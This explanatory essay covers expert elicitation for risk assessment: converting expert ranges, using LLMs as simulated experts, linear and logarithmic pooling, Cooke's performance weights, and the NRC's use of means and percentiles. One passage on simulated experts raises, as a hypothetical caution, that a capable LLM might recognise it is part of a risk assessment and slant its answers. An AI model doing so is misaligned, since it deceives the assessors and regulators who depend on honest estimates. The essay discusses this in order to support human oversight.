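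No protocol has clearly proved the most accurate, and Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured methods. But the protocols differ in whose beliefs their results represent. A 90% interval from SHELF represents the beliefs of an imaginary observer, and one from SSHAC is supposed to represent those of a whole technical community, while IDEA and Cooke's method combine the beliefs of particular people. Readers cannot tell which of these an interval represents from a label such as "90% interval from expert elicitation".

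### Rescaling an expert's range

Most protocols fix the percentiles in advance, but in the IDEA protocol the experts choose their own. Each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, and then says how confident they are that the truth lies between the low and the high. In experiments published in 2010, Andrew Speirs-Bridge and co-workers found that this format made experts less overconfident than asking them for a range with a preset confidence level. However, one expert's range may be a 60% interval and another's a 95% interval, so the analyst has to convert them to a common level.

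Suppose an expert estimates the probability that a certain type of attack succeeds. They give a low of 1%, a high of 20%, a best guess of 5%, and 70% confidence in the range. The simplest way to obtain a 90% interval is to stretch each side in proportion to the confidence:

new low = best − (best − low) × 90/70

new high = best + (high − best) × 90/70

This gives a range of −0.1% to 24%, but a probability can't be negative. The analyst could replace −0.1% with zero, though the range would then include the possibility that the attack never works, when the expert thought a probability as low as 1% was barely plausible.

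The error comes from measuring distance in percentage points. The low of 1% is four points below the best guess of 5%, while the high of 20% is fifteen points above it. As ratios, the two distances are almost equal, because the low is a fifth of the best guess and the high is four times as large. Multiplying the logarithmic distances from the best guess by the same 90/70 gives a range of 0.6% to 30%.

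When an analyst stretches an expert's 70% range to 90% in percentage points, the lower end becomes negative if the expert's low estimate is less than 22% of their best guess. This is common with small probabilities, and it always happens when the expert is unsure of a rare event's probability by a factor of ten. Stretching the range on a logarithmic scale keeps the lower end positive but can push a high probability above 100%. Using the logarithm of the odds avoids both problems.

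Other choices matter just as much, as this table shows for the same four answers.

| Conversion rule | 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Stretch percentage points by 90/70 | −0.1% to 24% |
| Stretch logarithms by 90/70 | 0.6% to 30% |
| Stretch log-odds by 90/70 | 0.6% to 28% |
| Stretch logarithms as for a bell curve | 0.4% to 45% |
| Fit a beta distribution that peaks at 5% | 1.7% to 37% |

Widening a 70% interval by a factor of 90/70 would give the correct 90% interval if the expert's belief were spread evenly on each side of the best guess. For a normal distribution, the factor is 1.59 because the last few percent of belief lie further out.

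The last row depends on what the expert meant by "best guess". SaferAI treats it as the mode, the most likely value, because research suggests that people tend to report the mode. For probabilities, it then fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 100%. The beta distribution that peaks at 5% and has a 70% probability of falling between 1% and 20% has a 27% probability of exceeding 20% and only a 3% probability of falling below 1%. Its mean, which is needed to calculate expected harm, is about 15%, three times the best guess.

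When an analyst converts an expert's answer into an interval, the result includes guesses about things the expert never said. The analyst can reduce this guesswork by showing the expert the interval and asking whether they accept it. Asking for small probabilities as "1 in 100" or "1 in 10,000" would also help, since people who work in whole percentages have few values to choose from near zero.

### Simulated experts

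SaferAI built nine models of cyberattacks, but human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them. For the other eight, SaferAI prompted a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to give estimates as five different cybersecurity specialists, such as the leader of a team that stages mock attacks on large companies. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The main arguments for simulated experts are lower cost and greater speed. Lorenz and Fritz note that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The results can also go out of date, and there is rarely money to bring the panel back. When Lorenz and Fritz reran the 2019 ice-sheet elicitation with simulated experts and added observations from after 2018, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11–28%.

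Murray, Quarks and colleagues compared experts simulated by an LLM with nine human experts on the ransomware model. The LLM's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. The model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack, so halving all three would cut the total to one-eighth. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the LLM did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The totals for the other eight models, which used only the LLM's estimates of AI's effect, may therefore be too low.

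The simulated experts also disagreed less among themselves than the humans did. Five personas of one LLM share the same training and probably the same mistakes, which might explain the closer agreement. In a rerun of the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas of one LLM gave first-round answers 2.4 percentage points apart, while the same persona on different LLMs gave answers 4.8 points apart. After the panel received feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between LLMs was still 4.4. A narrow spread among personas is therefore poor evidence of certainty, and comparing LLMs from different developers is more informative.

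The rerun used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both again came close to the humans on probabilities and diverged on the numbers of attackers and attempts, but Opus 4.1 expected larger increases at high levels of AI capability, so LLMs do not always err on the low side. Both also gave much lower figures for ransom payments, but this came from a different interpretation of the question, not a disagreement about risk. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do so pay $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but the written reasoning showed that four of the five personas on each panel had started from the product, $165,000, which is the average over all successful attacks. After the question was reworded, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every capability level.

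Agreement with human experts does not show that a model's estimate is right. In an earlier SaferAI study of malware development, two expert panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one panel, so it was well away from the other.

Tests against known answers are more convincing, and their results are mixed. Lorenz and Fritz hid the scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked simulated panels to predict them from the remaining scores. The two leading LLMs were off by only about 5 percentage points on average, but the panelists' plausible ranges often missed the true value. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven LLMs to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. Larger LLMs were more accurate, but more reasoning did not consistently help, and the 95% intervals contained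 the true value less than half the time. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) reports the same overconfidence on questions that call for order-of-magnitude estimates.

Analysts can correct some of this overconfidence. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of the answers to work out how much to widen each LLM's intervals, and the widened intervals came close to 95% coverage on the remaining questions in most cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) adapts Cooke's method, using seed questions to decide how much to trust each LLM on a panel. Both approaches need questions that have known answers and resemble the ones of interest. These studies used LLMs from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better, but no forecaster, human or LLM, can prove its accuracy on catastrophes that have not happened.

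The objection of circularity applies only to simulated experts because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, they are the same kind of system as those being assessed. An LLM's estimates reflect its training data, so it may overlook a danger that nobody has written about. A very capable LLM might also recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and slant its answers. Using a different developer's LLM would help only if the two did not share blind spots or motives. Policymakers may also be less willing to accept an LLM's estimate than a human expert's, even where the LLM forecasts as well. Jackson and colleagues conclude that assessors should use simulated experts under human oversight rather than exclude them.

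Murray, Barrett and colleagues suggest checking both kinds of expert by publishing predictions before an uplift study, an experiment that compares what people can do with and without AI. Attack data could provide another test. One SaferAI model predicts that once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data. Security firms should be able to detect an increase as large as the one predicted.

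## Combining expert distributions: linear or logarithmic pooling

An elicitation produces one answer per expert, but most readers want a single figure. Analysts usually combine the answers with a linear or logarithmic pool. When probabilities are small, the two pools can give results that differ by a factor of six or more, so the choice between them can affect the figure more than anything the experts said in discussion.

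The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities:

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

Here Pᵢ(A) is the probability expert i gives event A. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so with equal weights the pool is an ordinary average.

The logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities of each possible outcome x, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

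P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ

The constant c does the rescaling. For a yes/no event, the same pool is easier to calculate from the odds, p/(1 − p). The analyst averages the logarithms of the experts' odds and converts the result back to a probability.

Suppose three experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 30%. The linear pool, or mean, is 10.4%, and the median is 1%. The experts' odds are 0.0010, 0.0101 and 0.4286. Their geometric mean is 0.0163, which gives a logarithmic pool of 1.6%. For the forecasts of 4%, 8% and 20% discussed earlier, the logarithmic pool is 8.8%, the median is 8% and the linear pool is 10.7%. Under Abaluck's proposal with a 10% threshold, the laboratory could continue using the logarithmic pool or the median, but not using the linear pool.

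### Pooling whole distributions

Both formulas also work for an uncertain frequency, with probability densities in place of probabilities. Suppose two experts give lognormal distributions for the annual frequency of an accident, each with an error factor of 3. One median is 1 in 100,000 and the other is 1 in 1,000.

| Method, with equal weights | 90% interval | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1 in 235,000 to 1 in 425 | 1 in 1,580 |
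| Logarithmic pool | 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Average of the experts' percentiles | 1 in 5,900 to 1 in 660 | 1 in 1,580 |

The logarithmic pool is a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 in 10,000 and an error factor of 3. Its 90% interval doesn't overlap with either expert's. The linear pool has a peak for each expert and gives the logarithmic pool's interval a probability of only 3.6%. If two competent people give ranges that don't overlap, at least one of them is badly wrong, and a pooled interval as narrow as each of theirs hides this.

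Averaging percentiles has the same fault. Analysts often do it, as in many IDEA studies, because it needs only the numbers the experts wrote down. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% intervals are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives 5 to 6, a range both experts consider very unlikely. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports a test on 33 elicitations that included questions with known answers. In 18 of them, averaged percentiles missed the true values often enough to fail a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level.

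### Why no pool has every desirable property

A pool respects marginalisation if merging outcomes before pooling gives the same answer as merging them afterwards. Suppose two experts agree that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 10%. One assigns 9% to misuse and 1% to loss of control, and the other assigns the reverse. The linear pool gives 5% to each cause, for a total of 10%. In the logarithmic pool, the geometric mean is 3% for each cause and 90% for no catastrophe. These add up to 96%, so rescaling them to 100% raises the probability of a catastrophe from 6% to 6.25%. If the analyst had asked only whether a catastrophe would happen, the logarithmic pool would have given 10%.

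This lets whoever writes the questions influence the answer. A developer using a logarithmic pool could lower its headline risk estimate by dividing the catastrophe into causes on which its experts disagree. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives protection against this kind of manipulation as one of the main practical arguments for the linear pool.

The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, which statisticians call external Bayesianity. If everyone learns the same new fact, the pool gives the same result whether the experts update their probabilities before pooling or the analyst updates the pooled figure. Suppose the three experts at 0.1%, 1% and 30% learn of a warning sign that is ten times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The logarithmic pool rises from 1.6% to 14% in either order. The linear pool rises to 54% if the analyst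 pools first, but only to 30% if the experts update first. Under linear pooling, someone could therefore influence the result by choosing when to disclose the warning sign.

The linear pool fails this test because its weights stay fixed. The expert at 30% thought the warning sign much more likely than the others did, so seeing it should make that expert more credible. A person who believed that exactly one of the three experts was right, and thought each equally likely to be, would raise that expert's weight from 33% to 64%. Averaging the updated probabilities with the new weights gives 54%.

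No reasonable pool both respects marginalisation and is externally Bayesian. In the early 1980s, János Aczél, Carl Wagner and Kevin McConway proved that when there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools both respect marginalisation and keep any opinion that all the experts share. A linear pool is externally Bayesian only if it gives one expert all the weight. A single yes/no question avoids this conflict because it has no finer outcomes to merge, but most risk models have many outcomes.

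Pooling can also disturb independence, which matters in PRA. Suppose an accident requires two safeguards to fail, and two experts agree that the failures are independent. One puts the probability of each failure at 1% and the other at 50%. Averaging these gives 25.5% for each safeguard, and multiplying gives 6.5% for the accident. If each expert multiplies first, their results are 0.01% and 25%, with an average of 12.5%. The higher figure is correct for someone who thinks that one of the experts is right, because the failure of one safeguard would then be evidence that the other is weak too. Analysts who publish a pooled result should therefore state whether they pooled the inputs or the final answers. (The order matters for the logarithmic pool too, which gives 0.8% from the pooled inputs and 0.6% from the pooled final answers.)

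### Matching the pool to the evidence

No pooling rule has every desirable property, so the choice has to depend on where the experts' numbers came from. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows which rule gives the correct probability in various simulated situations with two sources.

Averaging is correct when each source describes a different possible case and only one case applies. One of their examples is a question about "Cambridge", which might mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of a yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the correct probability is 55%.

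Multiplying the odds is correct when two sources have independent evidence about the same case. Suppose both start from a probability of 50%, and one reaches 80% after examining an image while the other reaches 80% after reading the accompanying text. Each has odds of 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. Neither the linear nor the logarithmic pool can go above 80%, because both are averages. If the shared starting probability π is not 50%, multiplying would count it twice, so the rule becomes:

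combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × (1 − π)/π

The logarithmic pool is correct when both sources rely on the same evidence, since two people who read the same study and reach 80% are no more informative than one. It is also correct when two sources have independent evidence, start from 50%, and both exaggerate by reporting twice the log-odds their evidence supports.

Dietrich and List reach a similar view from their axioms. They favour logarithmic pooling for experts who share all their information and multiplicative pooling for those whose information is private. But experts with the same information can disagree only by interpreting it differently, and a geometric mean is less obviously the correct way to combine interpretations. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart found conditions under which the logarithmic pool matches what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the experts'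 opinions, but they describe them as restrictive.

Tammet and colleagues tested the effect of choosing the wrong rule by having simulated gamblers bet on the pooled probabilities. With independent evidence, a gambler who averaged had only 54% as much money after ten rounds as one who multiplied the odds. When the sources described alternative cases, the gambler who multiplied the odds lost money. The logarithmic pool was a good compromise between the two rules. With alternative cases, it lost only 0.002 bits per round, where a one-bit loss halves a gambler's wealth relative to the best gambler.

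That result does not hold for small probabilities. If the estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 30% describe three equally likely alternatives, the correct probability is their average, 10.4%. A gambler who used the logarithmic pool's 1.6% instead would lose 0.16 bits per round, about 80 times as much.

Experts on catastrophic AI risk have mostly read the same papers, and they disagree largely because they hold different theories of how AI will develop. If each expert's number assumes that their theory is correct, the theories are alternative cases, and the correct rule is a linear pool that weights each number by the probability of that expert's theory. Most experts, however, have already allowed for the chance that they are wrong, and then none of these rules is exact. Whoever collects the estimates should ask the experts whether they have made this allowance. If nobody asked, the linear pool is the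 better default for cost-benefit analysis, because its expected harm is always the average of the experts' expected harms.

### Can one forecast near zero dominate?

The usual objection to the logarithmic pool is that one very low forecast can drag down the result. If any expert gives a catastrophe a probability of zero, the pooled probability is also zero. If two experts give zero to different outcomes, the pool may be undefined, so Dietrich and List define it only for experts who give every outcome a probability above zero.

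A very low estimate from one expert can greatly reduce the logarithmic pool even if it isn't zero. If the expert at 0.1% (1 in 1,000) changes their answer to 1 in 1,000,000, the logarithmic pool falls from 1.6% to 0.16%, while the linear pool falls only from 10.4% to 10.3%. Few people can tell by introspection which of those two probabilities they believe, so the logarithmic pool would depend on a distinction the expert may be unable to make.

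Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, defend the logarithmic pool's sensitivity. In their example, one expert gives a probability of 0.1% and another gives 50%, so the logarithmic pool is about 3% and the linear pool about 25%. If both experts are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 0.1% chance happen 0.1% of the time, the low forecast must rest on very strong evidence, while the 50% forecast may rest on none. The pool should therefore be much closer to the low figure.

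The defence depends on calibration. The paper studies methods that learn from past results how much weight each expert deserves. It proves that no such method is sure to succeed if experts may give any forecast they like, because a single confident mistake can cause a larger loss than the method ever recovers. The paper's own method works if the experts are calibrated, or if they never understate a probability by more than a fixed factor. Nobody can check that condition for catastrophes, because an expert would need to make thousands of forecasts of 0.1% before anyone could tell whether the events happened 0.1% or 0.3% of the time.

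A single high estimate can keep the linear pool high, whereas a single low one can keep the logarithmic pool low. If the expert at 30% moves to 60%, the linear pool nearly doubles, from 10.4% to 20.4%, while the logarithmic pool rises only from 1.6% to 2.4%. With three equally weighted experts, the linear pool is always at least a third of the highest estimate, however low the other two are.

How much either distortion matters depends on which errors do the most harm. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) match the linear pool with the quadratic score, which treats 1% and 0.1% as almost the same forecast, and the logarithmic pool with the logarithmic score, which treats them as very different. Each pool guarantees the largest possible improvement in its matching score over picking an expert at random, whether or not the event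 happens. The difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to buy insurance, which favours the logarithmic score. But that score also imposes an enormous penalty on a near-zero forecast if the event happens, and the logarithmic pool risks producing such a forecast because one careless expert can push it towards zero.

The median is popular for summarising surveys because extreme answers in either direction have little effect on it. However, it does not reflect how far away the other answers are. It is 1% for our three experts and would still be 1% if the highest estimate were 90%. Medians for a set of mutually exclusive outcomes also may not add up to 100%. If three experts divide their belief among three outcomes as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for every outcome is 30%, and the total is 90%. An analyst can report the median as the answer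 of a typical expert, but shouldn't multiply it by the harm to get an expected loss.

### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Real forecasts provide some support for averaging log-odds. Ville Satopää and co-workers found in 2014 that the geometric mean of the odds beat several other ways of combining forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden cite this study and a 2021 analysis by Jaime Sevilla as evidence that the logarithmic pool performs very well on real data. The forum post *Aggregating forecasts* concludes more cautiously that other methods can outperform linear averaging, but that the theoretical case remains unclear.

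Tournament organisers often "extremize" the pooled result by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor γ greater than 1, which moves the pooled probability away from 50%. With γ = 2, a pooled 80% becomes 94%. Tammet and colleagues note that both Satopää's team and a group led by Jonathan Baron found that extremizing improved tournament scores. It probably helps because each forecaster knows something the others don't. If several people independently reach 80%, their combined evidence justifies more than 80%.

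The right factor depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. For two sources that start from 50%, Tammet and colleagues found these values:

| What the two sources report | Best γ |
|---|---|
| Independent evidence, correctly weighed | 2 |
| The same evidence, correctly weighed | 1 (no extremizing) |
| Independent evidence, each understating its log-odds by half | 4 |
| One shared and one private observation each | 1.2, but still inexact |

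Extremizing therefore helps when forecasters are too cautious or have different information. Experts on a catastrophic risk usually share most of their evidence, especially after a workshop held to exchange it. If they are also overconfident, as experts often are, the best extremizing factor could be below 1.

Extremizing also assumes that someone with no evidence would say 50%, which may be roughly right for a tournament question but is wrong for a rare disaster. Suppose two experts with independent evidence both say 5%. If they started from 50%, each has found evidence against the disaster, and the combined probability is 0.3%. If they started from 1%, each has found evidence for it, and the combined probability is 22%. Extremizing the three-expert pool of 1.6% with γ = 2 gives 0.03% from a starting point of 50%, but 2.6% from a starting point of 1%. An analyst who copied the tournament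 formula could cut the estimate of a catastrophic risk by a factor of 60 when the evidence supported raising it.

There are also too few past results to choose γ from. Even choosing between the linear pool's 10.4% and the logarithmic pool's 1.6% would take the outcomes of about 30 to 50 independent risks of this kind, if the results are to favour the better figure by 20 to 1 on average. The tournaments are reasonable evidence for logarithmic pooling of ordinary political forecasts, but for rare catastrophes they don't settle which pool to use or give a good reason to extremize.

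### Cooke's performance weights

The pools described so far weight every expert equally. Cooke's method also uses a linear pool, but it sets the weights from the experts' answers to seed questions. Each weight is proportional to the product of the expert's calibration score and information score.

The calibration score comes from counting where the true answers fall. An expert who gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divides the possible values into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If pⱼ are these expected shares, sⱼ are the observed shares and N is the number of seed questions, the analyst calculates:

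2N × Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ)

The result is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. The analyst compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to get the calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

The information score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a spread-out background distribution. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the expert's 90% intervals.

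Suppose there are ten seed questions. One true answer falls below Expert A's 5th percentile, four fall in each of the two middle bins, and one falls above the 95th percentile, which gives A a calibration score of 0.83. Expert B's bins contain three, two, two and three, for a score of 0.0018. Even if B's information score is twice A's, A receives 99.6% of the weight. Calibration scores vary so much more than information scores that experts gain little by giving unjustifiably narrow ranges. The usual version of the method also gives no weight to experts whose calibration scores are below a cutoff, which the analyst chooses to maximize the pool's performance on the seed questions. Often a single expert ends up with all the weight.

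Most experts do badly on this test. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 studies from 2006 onwards, on subjects from volcanoes to air traffic control. Only 133 of the 516 experts avoided rejection at the 5% level, although most panels had at least one who did. The best expert's score was generally at least 10,000 times the worst expert's.

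Differences this large could be due to luck. To test this, they built 1,000 artificial panels for each study by randomly dealing out the real experts' answers to each question among imaginary experts. If the real experts differed only through luck, their average calibration should exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others, though it does not show that ten seed questions can identify them reliably enough to set weights.

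Testing whether performance weights beat equal weights requires questions that played no part in setting the weights. Analysts rarely learn the answers to the questions they care about, so they set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and test the pool on the rest. With ten seed questions, they average the results over all 45 ways to choose the eight. Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue, found that performance weights beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke found an advantage in 26 of 33 later studies, and Cooke and colleagues in 42 of 49. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of performance weights winning at least 42 of 49 would be about 1 in 5 million.

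"Better" here means a higher product of calibration and information, and performance weights owe their whole advantage to information. On the test questions, equal weights had the higher average calibration score, 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights thus produce noticeably narrower intervals that are slightly less reliable. That is probably a good trade for estimating food poisoning cases. It is less attractive for a catastrophe, where an interval that misses the true value can do far more harm than one that is too wide.

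The tests also compared single best estimates. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of the pooled distribution was close to 200 whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance. Across 570 questions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from the equally weighted linear pool and 1.65 times the error from the performance-weighted pool. Most of the improvement therefore comes from asking experts for whole distributions and pooling those, since the equally weighted pool's error was only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted pool's.

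The weights can also be unstable. Cooke and colleagues repeatedly recalculated them for the ice-sheet study, using 13 of its 16 seed questions each time. Eight of the 20 experts in their data received some weight at least once, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from 0 to 1. A published interval can therefore depend on which few seed questions the organisers included. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote much of the research in its favour, although the data are public and others have analysed them. An AI risk study with good seed questions would do well to calculate both versions and treat a large difference between them as a warning.

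### When not to combine

Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argued that analysts sometimes shouldn't combine them. Experts on climate change, his subject, may disagree because they have different models of how the climate works. Averaging their judgments treats the share of experts who hold a view as the probability that the view is right, but that share depends on whom the organisers invited and who accepted.

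Suppose two more experts join the three-expert panel. They share the theory of the expert at 30% and give the same answer for the same reasons. They bring no new evidence, but the linear pool rises from 10.4% to 18.2% and the logarithmic pool from 1.6% to 5.7%. The median rises from 1% to 30%, although it is resistant to extreme answers.

Keith would instead work through the decision separately for each expert to see whether the disagreement matters. The two experts' median accident frequencies are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year. If the regulator's limit for the mean is 1 in 100, the plant passes under both experts' distributions, and the analyst doesn't need to combine them. If the limit is 1 in 5,000, the plant passes under the first expert's distribution and fails under the second's. It also fails with the linear pool's mean of 1 in 1,580 and passes with the logarithmic pool's 1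 in 8,000. The analyst would then be settling a scientific dispute by choosing a formula, when the regulator could have asked for research into which expert is right.

The main reply is that somebody has to decide before the research is finished. A regulator with two incompatible reports will either combine them informally or follow the expert they like better, and nobody else can check the weights they used. Clemen and Winkler (1999) also point out that people consult several experts to get as much information as possible, and choosing one expert discards most of it. An analyst could instead keep the whole range of opinions as an imprecise probability, which the survey *Opinion Pooling* covers alongside the ordinary pools. That avoids choosing weights, but a regulator can't determine from "between 0.1% and 30%" whether the risk exceeds a 10% threshold.

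Keith's objection is strongest when a pooled figure replaces the individual judgements, and much weaker when the analyst publishes those too. A reader who sees estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 30% next to a linear pool of 10.4% can tell that nearly all of the pooled risk comes from one expert, and can find out why that expert's estimate is so high.

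## Reporting a mean with the 5th and 95th percentiles

Analysts must describe a distribution, whether from one expert or from a pool, in a few numbers. Nuclear analysts usually give the mean with the 5th and 95th percentiles, and regulators compare the mean with a limit. The first reactor studies used medians instead, and the reasons for the change apply to any field with very uncertain estimates.

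### From medians to means

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400, 1975) put the median frequency of core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It gave component failure rates lognormal distributions, combined them by Monte Carlo simulation, and used the 5th and 95th percentiles as bounds. On its graphs of how often accidents would cause a given number of deaths, it put the uncertainty in frequency at a factor of about 5 in either direction.

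A median can stay the same however wide the bounds are. With an error factor of 5, a median of 1 in 20,000 corresponds to a mean of about 1 in 12,000. The Lewis review group thought the bounds were far too narrow. If the error factor were really 30, the median would still be 1 in 20,000, but the mean would be 1 in 2,400.

In its safety goals of 1986, the NRC chose mean estimates for judging whether plants met its numerical objectives. Four years later, NUREG-1150 reported both measures, along with the percentiles. These are its results for one reactor at the Surry plant in Virginia, in core damage accidents per million years of operation:

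| Cause | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal events (equipment failures and human errors) | 6.8 | 23 | 40 | 130 |
| Fire | 0.54 | 8.3 | 11 | 38 |
| Earthquakes, first hazard study | 0.39 | 15 | 120 | 440 |
| Earthquakes, second hazard study | 0.30 | 6.1 | 25 | 100 |

The mean for internal events is 1 in 25,000 per year, and the 90% credible interval runs from 1 in 147,000 to 1 in 7,700. The earthquake rows use the two hazard studies that later prompted the SSHAC process. Their medians differ by a factor of 2.5 and their means by nearly 5, because the first study assigned more probability to very high hazards.

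Since 1998, the NRC has applied means to individual decisions through Regulatory Guide 1.174, now in its third revision as *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). A plant owner who wants to change the terms of the plant's licence estimates the effect on core damage frequency (how often the reactor core suffers severe damage) and large early release frequency (how often a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away). The NRC treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 in a million per year as very small. It will consider an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 per year if the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000 per year, and normally refuses anything larger. The limits for large early releases are ten times lower. *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis* (Deng, 2018) quotes the guide's second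 revision, which states that the "appropriate numerical measures" for the initial comparison with these limits "are mean values".

### How far the mean can move

For a lognormal distribution, the formulas given earlier, σ = ln(error factor)/1.645 and mean/median = exp(σ²/2), give the ratios in this table. The mean falls at percentile Φ(σ/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Error factor | Mean ÷ median | Percentile at which the mean falls | Share of the mean that comes from values above the 95th percentile |
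|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 63rd | 16% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 76th | 40% |
| 30 | 8.5 | 85th | 66% |
| 100 | 50 | 92nd | 88% |
| 224 | 224 | 95th | 95% |
| 1,000 | 6,700 | 98th | 99% |

The mean exceeds the 95th percentile when σ²/2 is greater than 1.645σ, or when σ is greater than 3.29. A σ of 3.29 corresponds to an error factor of about 224, or a 90% interval whose top is about 50,000 times its bottom. Above that value, the mean lies outside the interval, so reporting it with the 5th and 95th percentiles looks like a misprint.

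Reactor studies rarely reach that point. According to a 1997 NRC staff paper cited in NUREG-1855 (Drouin et al.), the means in typical PRAs fell at about the 70th to 80th percentile. For a lognormal distribution, this implies an error factor between about 6 and 16. A regulator who required the mean to be below a limit therefore in effect required a 70–80% probability that the true frequency was below it. For an estimate with an error factor of 100, the same rule would mean requiring a 92% probability.

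### Comparing the mean with a limit

One practical reason for regulators to prefer means is that the means of the parts add up to the mean of the total. NUREG-1150 divided Surry's internal events into seven types of accident, whose means add up to the total's mean of 40 per million years. The seven medians add up to 16, but the median for the total is 23. The 95th percentiles add up to 157, but the 95th percentile for the total is 130. Means can also be subtracted, so the mean increase in risk from a change to a plant is the mean afterwards minus the mean before. Subtracting medians or 95th percentiles generally gives the wrong answer.

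The mean also reflects the analysts' uncertainty, at least about what they included in the model. Drouin and colleagues cite this as an advantage over the median, but they warn that no single number contains all the information in a distribution.

The 5th and 95th percentiles supply some of the information that a mean alone leaves out. In 2007, NRC staff presented a draft of NUREG-1855 to a panel of the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Graham Wallis, a consultant to the committee, said that a PRA usually produces a number such as 10⁻⁶ and asked what measure of uncertainty came with it. "Is this a plus or minus?" he asked, according to the transcript, *ACRS Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment Meeting* (NRC, 2007). A plus or minus would not work for most reactor results. With an error factor of 10, the standard deviation is 2.5 times the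 mean, so subtracting one standard deviation from the mean would give a negative frequency. The percentiles avoid this problem and show that the uncertainty is lopsided.

The percentiles also let a reader estimate the chance that the true frequency exceeds a guideline. Surry's mean for internal events is 40 per million years, which is below the guideline of 100 per million (1 in 10,000) that Regulatory Guide 1.174 later adopted for a plant's total. The 95th percentile is 130, so there is more than a 5% chance that the true frequency exceeds the guideline. Fitting a lognormal distribution to the median and 95th percentile puts the chance at about 8%.

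NRC reviewers still decide mainly on the mean. Under NUREG-1855, the evidence they want depends on how close the mean is to the guideline:

| Where the mean lies | What NRC reviewers look for |
|---|---|
| At least about ten times below the guideline | A plan to monitor performance, and an argument that shared failure data do not affect the result; generally no audit |
| Within a factor of ten, but not close | The same, with closer scrutiny of the model's peer review; an audit is unlikely |
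| Slightly below or slightly above | A calculation of the effect of shared failure data, and extra measures to offset the risk; an audit is likely |
| Well above | An overall reduction in the plant's risk, or a more realistic analysis if the owner thinks the estimate is too high; otherwise normally a refusal |

If the mean is in the second row but the 95th percentile is in the third, as with Surry's internal events, the reviewers apply the second row. When the mean is close to the guideline, they look harder at the whole distribution, and the owner must treat every relevant modelling assumption as important and show what happens to the result under an alternative. When the mean is further away, the owner only has to identify the assumptions that could bring the result up to the guideline.

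That last requirement matters because the comparison can depend on a choice that the percentiles do not show, such as which study to use. Surry's means for internal events, fire and earthquakes add up to 76 per million years, which is under 100, if the second earthquake study is used, and to 171 if the first is used. NUREG-1150 kept the two results separate, much as Keith would have advised.

### Components that share an unknown failure rate

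The table of reviewers' requirements refers to shared failure data because analysts often ignore its effect, which makes the mean too low. A plant may have two valves of the same model, either of which can open a cooling line. If analysts estimate both failure probabilities from the same records, any error in the records affects both estimates. Nuclear analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation.

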